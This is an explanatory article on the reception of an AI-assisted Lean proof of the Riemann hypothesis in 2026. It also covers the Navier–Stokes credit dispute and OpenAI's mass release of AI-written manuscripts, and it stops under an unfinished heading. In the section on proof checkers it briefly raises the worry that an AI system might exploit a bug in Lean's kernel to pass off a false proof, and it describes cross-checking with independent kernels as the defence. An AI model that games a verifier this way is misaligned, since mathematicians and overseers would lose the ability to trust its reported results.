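# Mathematicians' reactions to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as reported by NPR in November 2026

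## The NPR report, the Riemann hypothesis and computer-checked proof

The US public radio network NPR broadcast Geoff Brumfiel's report *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* (2026) on its news programme All Things Considered on 26 November 2026. The report covers mathematicians' reactions to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had published the proof six days earlier, after working on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In its summary, NPR treats the hypothesis as verified and asks whether anyone will ever understand the result.

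In October, the rival company OpenAI had released a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Quanta Magazine covered in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). That result left Riemann's own conjecture open and is not the one NPR reported on. Brumfiel returned to the subject on Weekend Edition Saturday on 28 November with *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* (2026). According to NPR's summary, mathematicians were still trying to work out whether AI had really solved the problem. By then the maintainers of Lean, the software that checked the proof, had already declared "full confidence" in it, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

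### Counting primes

A prime number, such as 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13, is a whole number greater than 1 that has no factors except 1 and itself. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, but at first glance they follow no pattern, and the primes already found do not show where the next one will fall. Mathematicians can, however, predict how common primes should be on average, as the mathematician Kit Yates explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

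The prime-counting function π(x) is the number of primes up to x. (The symbol has nothing to do with the circle.) π(10) = 4, because the primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. At the end of the eighteenth century, Carl Friedrich Gauss and Adrien-Marie Legendre conjectured how fast this function grows. Near a large number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, ln t is about 13.8, so about one number in fourteen is prime.

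Adding up these densities from the bottom to x gives an estimate of π(x), the logarithmic integral:

li(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt / ln t

In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved that the ratio of π(x) to li(x) approaches 1 as x grows, a result known as the prime number theorem. The percentage error of the estimate therefore approaches zero, but the theorem leaves open how many primes the estimate can be off by.

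For x = 1,000,000, the true count is 78,498 and li(x) is about 78,628, which is too high by 130, or less than 0.2 per cent. A cruder formula, x divided by ln x, is off by 6,116. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the size of the error in li(x).

### The zeta function and its zeros

Riemann's route to the primes runs through a function that at first sight has nothing to do with them. For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

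ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century that this sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes, with one factor 1/(1 − 1/p^s) for each prime p. Each factor expands into 1 + 1/p^s + 1/p^(2s) + …, and multiplying the expansions produces the term 1/n^s exactly once for every whole number n, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The zeta function therefore contains complete information about the primes.

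Riemann let s be a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Its real part, a, and its imaginary part, b, give its position in a plane, a units across and b units up. The infinite sum has a finite value only where the real part exceeds 1, but there is exactly one way to continue the function smoothly to every other complex number except s = 1.

A zero of the function is a value of s at which ζ(s) = 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find, and mathematicians call them trivial. All the others lie in the critical strip, the region where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that all these nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, so they all lie on one vertical line, the critical line. The lowest nontrivial zero above the horizontal axis is at about 1/2 + 14.13i.

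An exact formula links the zeros to the primes. It counts the primes and their powers up to x, giving each power of a prime p the weight ln p. The total is x, minus one term x^ρ/ρ for each nontrivial zero ρ, minus some corrections that stay small. The term for a zero ρ = β + γi is a wave whose height is x^β divided by the size of ρ. The real part β therefore determines how fast the wave's height grows, while the imaginary part γ determines how quickly it oscillates as x increases. These waves add up to the error in the prime count.

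Zeros also come in mirror pairs, so a zero with real part β has a partner with real part 1 − β. A zero to the left of the critical line would therefore have a partner to the right, whose wave would grow faster than the square root of x. For example, a pair with real parts 1/4 and 3/4 would add a wave that grows like x^(3/4). When x is one trillion, x^(3/4) is a billion, while the square root is a million. Growth is as slow as the symmetry permits when all the zeros are on the line. This is why Andreas Maier, in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), can describe the hypothesis as giving the best possible control over how far the count strays from its expected value. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis keeps the zeros at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip, which limits the error less tightly.

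Lowell Schoenfeld turned this into an explicit bound in 1976. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, he showed, then for every x from 2,657 upwards π(x) and li(x) differ by less than

√x · ln(x) / (8π)

where π is now the ordinary circle constant. For one million, √x is 1,000, ln(x) is about 13.816 and 8π is about 25.13, so the bound comes to about 550. The actual error of 130 is comfortably inside it. The same calculation for larger x gives the following figures.

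| x | Primes up to x | Amount by which li(x) is too high | Maximum error under the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| one million | 78,498 | 130 | about 550 |
| one billion | 50,847,534 | 1,701 | about 26,000 |
| one trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | about 1.1 million |
| 10^18 | 24,739,954,287,740,860 | 21,949,555 | about 1.65 billion |

Figures like these are evidence for the hypothesis, and there was a great deal of such evidence before 2026. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that a computer search had shown that every nontrivial zero up to a height of three trillion lies on the critical line. But there are infinitely many zeros, so only a proof can cover them all. A standard example in number theory of how long runs of cases can mislead is li(x), which is larger than the true count of primes in every case that anyone has computed, including those in the table. John Littlewood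 proved in 1914 that the difference changes sign infinitely often.

### What depended on the hypothesis

Riemann thought the statement very probable. He wrote in 1859 that a rigorous proof would be desirable, but that he had put the search aside after a few brief failed attempts because he did not need a proof for his immediate purpose. David Hilbert included the hypothesis in his 1900 list of problems, and mathematicians later built a large body of work on the assumption that it was true. According to Yates, hundreds of theorems begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …".

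Many such theorems assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the same statement for a wider family of functions related to the zeta function. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller published a test for whether a number is prime, but he could prove that it was both fast and always right only by assuming the generalised hypothesis. A test proved to be both without that assumption came in 2002. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, which number theorists use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Yates does not expect the result to change many people's lives or to yield a new technology at once. Its immediate effect is on mathematics, where results that had assumed the hypothesis became unconditional.

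The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, named them in 2000 and offered one million dollars for the first correct solution to each. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede say the prizes were meant to bolster mathematical research at the turn of the millennium, and they call the Riemann hypothesis the problem that mathematicians most widely regard as the most important. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof of another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

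The Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, is the only one of the seven that the institute has declared solved. Under the rules it adopted in 2018, a solution must appear in a recognised publication, and the institute then waits at least two years for the mathematical community to accept it.

### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians usually need months to read and verify an announced proof of a well-known conjecture. The main verdict on this one came within a day, because Alpöge had released the proof in a form that a computer can check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), by the mathematician Mitchell Taylor, describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs. Lean users share Mathlib, a large library of verified mathematics on which new proofs can build.

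A formal proof includes every logical step. On paper, for example, one line is enough to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Lean defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. A mathematician proving the claim in Lean has to supply the r for the sum, which is k + m, and then use laws of addition already in the library to show that (k + k) + (m + m) equals (k + m) + (k + m). Automatic routines fill in much of this detail, but the finished proof is still a full chain of elementary steps.

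A small component of Lean, the kernel, then checks that chain and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that no proof counts until the kernel has checked it. Nobody has to trust the author of a proof, human or machine, as long as the kernel is sound.

That condition became a concern in 2026, when AI models turned out to be very good at finding bugs in software, including Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof as valid. Breitner calls the worry theoretical because he has seen no AI agent try this without being explicitly asked. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, since these are unlikely to share a bug.

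Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, later introduced a checker called con-leche in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The checker comes with a mathematical proof of its own consistency. If ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, the checking method cannot accept a proof of a false statement. The software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still contain a fault, so Breitner also produced a version in a second programming language, where the same fault is very unlikely to recur.

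### What a person still has to check

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement is the one the author intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that look like this theorem, and Lean accepts them as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

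This slip would do little harm, since the kernel would reject any proof of a false statement. The opposite slip, which makes the statement too easy to prove, is more dangerous. If an author accidentally required n to be both above 2 and below 2, no number would meet the condition. The theorem would then be true only because it covered no cases, and a valid proof of it would be worthless.

Such errors are harder to rule out for some theorems than for others. For the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, Xena describes a draft formal statement that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because the library still lacks some of the necessary definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. In that proof, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement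 means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

The Riemann hypothesis is in a much better position because David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), put a formal statement of it into Mathlib well before anyone had a proof. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is included because the zeta function has no value there, while Lean requires every function to return one. Specialists had time to compare this statement with Riemann's conjecture before there was a proof that might influence their judgment.

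Two further checks help confirm that the code proves what is claimed. The first confirms that the final theorem exactly matches the statement in the library, since a large body of code can prove something slightly different from its description. The second concerns axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. An author could in principle add the conclusion as an axiom, so Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ran this test on Alpöge's main theorems and found only the three standard axioms.

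### Formal proofs and readable proofs

Mathematicians write most of their proofs for other mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede point out that these proofs are often incomplete, that they rely on unstated background knowledge, and that small mistakes are not rare. Readers fill the gaps themselves. But a readable proof can convey its main idea, so a specialist learns why the statement is true and may be able to use the same idea elsewhere. A formal proof has no gaps, but its main idea may be very hard to find among the steps.

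Until recently, mathematicians nearly always had a readable proof before a computer-checked one. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and number theorists had studied it for decades before Anthropic produced a formal version of 13 million lines. The formal version added certainty to an argument that experts already understood.

One reason for this order was the amount of work formalisation took. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours. Assuming research mathematics takes twenty times as much effort, formalising OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken people 132,800 hours, whereas OpenAI's formal check took 17 hours. The factor of twenty is a guess, and the comparison is between human working hours and machine running time, but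 even after a large correction the reduction in time would be enormous.

Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Frank Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no paper in ordinary mathematical language accompanied it. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before any of them could explain the argument, a reversal of the usual order. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Buzzard said, as quoted in Neal McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). In a lecture that summer, the mathematician Terence Tao had already called the work that remains after such a proof "proof digestion", which includes explaining the result, refereeing it, publishing it and finding the right proof to replace the first one.

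## September 2026: the Navier–Stokes proof and the complaint that it taught little

On 8 September 2026, about ten weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The announcement set off a public quarrel over credit. It also raised the question of what mathematicians gain from a correct proof that few of them understand, which is the question behind Brumfiel's November report. Brumfiel had covered the Navier–Stokes proof for NPR on 22 September.

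### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. They treat the fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. For a fluid that cannot be compressed and has density 1, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and moment, p is the pressure and ν is the viscosity, or internal friction. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it travels. On the right, pressure pushes the fluid from areas of high pressure to areas of low pressure, viscosity evens out differences in speed, and f stands for any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation rules out compression. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

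A singularity occurs if the fluid starts out moving smoothly and its speed then grows without limit within a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations stop describing a real fluid at a singularity. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but he could not show that they always remain smooth. Settling the question would matter little for engineering. Tao (2026) noted in a post on 3 September that fluid simulation is already a mature subject, and that a proof either way would not radically change weather forecasting.

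For a long time most experts expected no singularity. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the Spanish mathematician Diego Córdoba said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Opinion began to shift after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo studied a frictionless fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. Their computer simulations strongly suggested a singularity. In 2022 Hou and Jiajie Chen proved that the singularity was real by accounting for every possible numerical error. But that fluid had a wall to push against, and the Millennium Prize problem concerns a fluid without walls.

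### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI described its effort in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they had the model work on all the open ones. It operated as groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

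The researchers also gave the agents some easier problems, including the Euler equations with no outside force, for which nearly 100 agents found a singularity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. It used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents found the proof themselves, but people chose the problem and redirected the search.

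The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version. Work on this one problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text a language model produces. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, put the computing cost at several million dollars. According to Live Science, the company said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

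The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. Its core speeds up as it shrinks, and the shrinking keeps the total energy finite. If the speed in the core doubles, its kinetic energy per unit volume quadruples, so the core's energy stays constant only if its volume falls to a quarter.

### A force that stays smooth

In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest and an outside force sets it moving. A singularity would be easy to produce if any force were allowed. A mathematician could choose any incompressible motion whose speed becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force it requires. Normally that force would become infinite too. The difficulty is finding a motion whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow enormously but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

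Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years on a method for doing this. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it with a simplified equation, N(u) = f, in which N stands for all the terms that describe the motion. The method starts from a gentle flow u₁ with a smooth force f₁ and adds a much finer ripple u₂. The ripple has to be fairly strong, but it must also nearly satisfy

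N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁) ≈ 0

so that the force needs only a tiny correction. The next round adds a still finer ripple to the result, and so on without end. In a post of 8 September, Tao (2026) describes how the larger flow amplifies each ripple exponentially, so that the ripple takes over just in time for the next round. The ripples have almost no effect back on the larger flow. In the limit the flow becomes singular.

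The force must be smooth, which means it has derivatives of every order. Each derivative of a wave multiplies its height by its frequency. A correction to the force with a height of one millionth and a frequency of 1,000 has a first derivative of about 0.001, a second of about 1 and a third of about 1,000. The heights of the corrections therefore have to fall faster than any power of the frequency rises. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was too rough for the Millennium problem.

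The official problem allows such a force because Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote it for the Clay Mathematics Institute, listed four statements and made a proof of any one of them count as a solution. In statements A and B, there is no outside force, and the motion stays smooth from every suitable smooth start. In statements C and D, smoothness can break down, and a smooth force is allowed. (A and C concern unbounded space, while B and D concern a fluid that repeats periodically.) OpenAI proved C and D. But C is not the exact opposite of A, since a fluid might break down under a carefully designed force and still stay smooth whenever no force acts on it.

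Most experts usually leave the force out of the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether a singularity forms. Scientific American concluded in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that OpenAI had solved the problem as written, though not as many experts imagine it. It was also unclear whether the method could ever work without the force. Two weeks later, Howlett wrote in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof appeared to be eligible for the prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

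### The dispute over credit

Rumours about Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, prompted OpenAI's effort. According to Smithsonian magazine, Alpöge had used one of Anthropic's models earlier that year to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. He and Buckmaster had taken up Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method about a year earlier, with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. On 15 August they obtained a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force, and by 22 August they had verified it in Lean.

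They wanted to rewrite the proof for human readers before releasing it, but decided not to wait once word reached OpenAI. Buckmaster posted their results just before midnight on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, with a statement in which he described his dealings with the company and said he was not accusing anyone. Scientific American reported that, according to Buckmaster's statement, OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result in a call on 6 September. The paper would acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He said Bubeck wanted to leave out Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. By Buckmaster's account, when he threatened to go public, he was told, "Why would you ruin your career?"

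Bubeck gave his own version the next day, which TNW reported in *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He said that he had first contacted Alpöge to coordinate the two releases, and was surprised to learn on the call that the pair had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes. He said the two sides then brainstormed options. He denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work, and apologised for one remark. TNW could not independently verify either account of the private conversations.

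The more serious question was whether OpenAI's system had benefited from the pair's unpublished work, since they had been using Codex. Buckmaster said he had asked about this. Bubeck told him that the model had no access to his prompts, but did not answer when he asked about training. In its announcement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It also pointed out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result needs no outside force, while the pair's does.

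Those differences make simple copying less likely, but the rumour may still have influenced the choice of method. Scientific American took Buckmaster's statement to mean that OpenAI turned to the version with an outside force only after hearing of his work, whereas the company says it gave the versions with and without a force to separate groups of agents. Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), raised the wider question of whether researchers can trust AI companies enough to use their tools on unpublished discoveries.

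Mathematicians disagreed much less about the earlier work. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also credits Fan Zheng, whose work with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is cited in OpenAI's paper. The society celebrated the result as a milestone but objected that only OpenAI had access to the model. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine, adding that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

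### The result without a force

On 20 November, the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity with no outside force at all. This closed the gap that critics had found in September. The sequence of results is easy to confuse:

| Announced | Equations | Outside force | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Euler | smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster |
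| 8 September | Euler | none | OpenAI |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | smooth | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Euler | none | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes | none | Alpöge and Buckmaster |

The November proof for Navier–Stokes uses a flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, rather than the endless series of ripples. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this as one of the approaches that experts had expected. If each repetition is half the size of the one before, the equations make the fluid move twice as fast and the repetition last a quarter as long. If the first repetition takes one second, all of them together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without bound as that time approaches.

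A computer first finds a flow that almost satisfies the equations in this way, and the proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. This approach is more like Chen and Hou's than Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's, so the November result does not show that the latter method can work without the force.

### Solving a problem without learning from it

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had warned that AI might harm the study of these equations by solving their most famous problem. He thought it increasingly realistic that a mostly AI-generated solution would appear in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He gave his reason more directly on 7 September, writing that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" for developing understanding and insight, and that without that understanding even Navier–Stokes matters far less than popular accounts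 suggest. If he is right, a famous open problem is valuable largely for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it, and an answer without those ideas can remove the incentive to look for them.

The first AI-written proofs gave his complaint some support. Buckmaster called the original version of the Euler argument the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and apologised for releasing a paper he described as "AI slop". He and Alpöge had been rewriting the arguments for weeks. Tao learned the main ideas in a half-hour phone call with Buckmaster but still expected to need more work to digest them.

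The complaint applies only partly to the September results. Specialists could recognise the general strategy because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published it before any AI system completed it. They lacked a clear account only of the last step, which makes the force smooth, and they are well placed to write one because they already know the strategy. Fefferman was thrilled that the problem had been solved. Buckmaster thought the larger news was how much AI models could now do, and called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, took up the comparison and asked whether mathematics itself was about to be "solved".

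A similar complaint arose over another of Alpöge's results, which Kakaes described in *Transformation*, Quanta's column on mathematics and AI. On 23 August Alpöge had announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means, roughly, that its points can be labelled consistently with triples of complex numbers. Mathematicians had wondered about this since 1947. The paper, written with Claude, was nearly 100 pages long, and the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. Abouzaid said that this made mathematicians confident that it was true, but that the effort to digest the proof had only just begun.

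Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago had already done enough of the calculations to convince himself that the result was true, and had written a note that streamlined and clarified the argument. He expects mathematicians to generalise the construction into "a little bit of a zoo" of new examples. He thinks that without AI, his generation might have died not knowing the answer.

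## October 2026: OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. They concern 372 problems from most areas of mathematics. One manuscript proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which was the closest anyone had come to proving Riemann's own conjecture before Alpöge's proof in November. The quasi-Riemann proof came with a paper that specialists could read, and within two weeks some of them could explain where its ideas came from. Specialists had not yet studied most of the other manuscripts this closely.

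### What mathematicians had asked for

OpenAI had given some warning in its 21 September statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised its own mathematicians. By then, more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They warned that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

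After the letter, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They and the company agreed instead to create an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) responded to suspicions that the group was a front for OpenAI. He wrote that the members take no payment and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

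The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Traditionally, mathematicians understand the arguments they publish, have checked them personally and take responsibility for them. They also travel to explain important work and answer questions. AI models can now produce arguments that the people who prompted them cannot follow, which leaves nobody to do this.

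AGMAI recommended the usual procedure of preprint, journal and talks for AI-generated proofs that a mathematician fully understands, and a longer list of steps for proofs that nobody understands yet. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but it followed only part of it.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Continued, and defended the practice |
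| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking into alternatives |
| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Published both for ten results |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
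| Write readable papers that cite earlier ideas | Promised better writing and citations in future releases |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42 per cent |
| Pay for work on human understanding, with existing non-profits choosing the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The most basic disagreement was over closed models. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working towards a responsible release of the model and had to keep testing its internal models on mathematics to develop such tools. Until the model was released, mathematicians could study its answers but could not ask it to explain a step or try a variation.

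### One prompt, one agent

The Navier–Stokes effort had used about 10,000 agents at once. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results each came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimated the computing cost of an average result at between $100 and $1,000, which a university department could afford if it had access to the model.

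The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 per cent. By OpenAI's own classification, 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems attempted. But many of these problems were very hard. Leech and colleagues found 90 of them on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

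One of the results that is easy to state concerns how many colours it takes to paint an infinite flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Seven colours were known to be enough, and five had not been ruled out. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, one manuscript in the release rules out five, which would leave six or seven as the answer.

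The same catalogue quotes a warning from OpenAI's repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719. It had formalised the main results of 300 of these, or 42 per cent, and by 8 October it had also revised more than a dozen manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Leech and colleagues counted 14 repairs and considered that normal for research at this level. Buzzard's blog Xena reported that the share with Lean code had risen to about 45 per cent by November.

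The Lean proofs were more reliable than the prose. On 20 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. A certificate does not show that the formal statement matches the original problem, and four days after the release Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed the match across the collection.

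An error in one manuscript could also invalidate others that depend on it. For example, one 62-page paper is about whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its argument relies on two other new manuscripts from the same release, and nobody outside OpenAI had yet confirmed either of them.

A correct manuscript could still be useless to a reader. Melissa Lee, in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), described a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript solving one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is one reader's view of one paper, but AGMAI had asked AI companies to prevent such problems before publishing.

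### What the quasi-Riemann hypothesis states

The Riemann hypothesis puts every nontrivial zero in the middle of the critical strip, on the line at 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is much more modest. It is the statement that some fixed number θ, smaller than 1, exists such that

ζ(s) ≠ 0 whenever the real part of s is greater than θ

Before October, number theorists could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the strip, and that region narrows with height. Zeros high in the strip could therefore have had real parts arbitrarily close to 1. A fixed θ below 1 bounds the real parts of zeros at every height.

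OpenAI's 199-page manuscript, dated 30 September, proves the statement with θ = 7/8, so no nontrivial zero has a real part above 7/8. Because these zeros come in pairs mirrored around real part 1/2, none has a real part below 1/8 either. Together, the two bounds rule out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

In November, Aaronson said that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the critical line. This is OpenAI's original October figure, since 7/8 − 1/2 = 3/8. Other papers had already improved it slightly. Liu's *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), dated 12 October, lowers θ from 0.875 to about 0.874957. A few days later, Sang's *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered it to 0.8748867. That is 0.0001133 below OpenAI's value, and it would take about 3,300 reductions of that size to reach 1/2.

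OpenAI's theorem also covers every Dirichlet L-function, so it rules out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of these functions extremely close to 1. Number theorists had never managed to do this and had to work around Siegel zeros in many theorems.

### A detour through a larger number system

The proof approaches the zeta function indirectly, through a larger number system made up of all numbers a + b√−3 in which a and b are fractions. This system has its own zeta function, ζ_F, and a family of related functions called Hecke L-functions. The main part of the argument shows that ζ_F and a large class of these L-functions have no zeros with real part above 7/8.

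Getting back to the ordinary zeta function is short work. Liu's paper sets out the general identity, and its simplest case is

ζ_F(s) = ζ(s) · L(s)

Here L(s) is the Dirichlet L-function that begins

L(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/4^s − 1/5^s + 1/7^s − 1/8^s + …

The sign is plus for numbers one above a multiple of 3 and minus for numbers one below, and multiples of 3 are left out. If ζ had a zero with real part 0.9, the product would also be zero there, because L(s) is finite everywhere. ζ_F would then have a zero with real part 0.9, which the main argument has already excluded. The same reasoning with other pairs of factors covers the rest of the Dirichlet L-functions.

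The company also supplied a Lean proof for the zeta function and the Dirichlet L-functions. The formal statement is nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function already in Mathlib, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for a mistake in it. They also pointed to a rerun of the check outside OpenAI. But according to the repository, this result, the best in the release, did not come from the standard procedure, so OpenAI's averages, including the three-hour figure, do not show what it took to produce.

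### How far 7/8 is from 1/2

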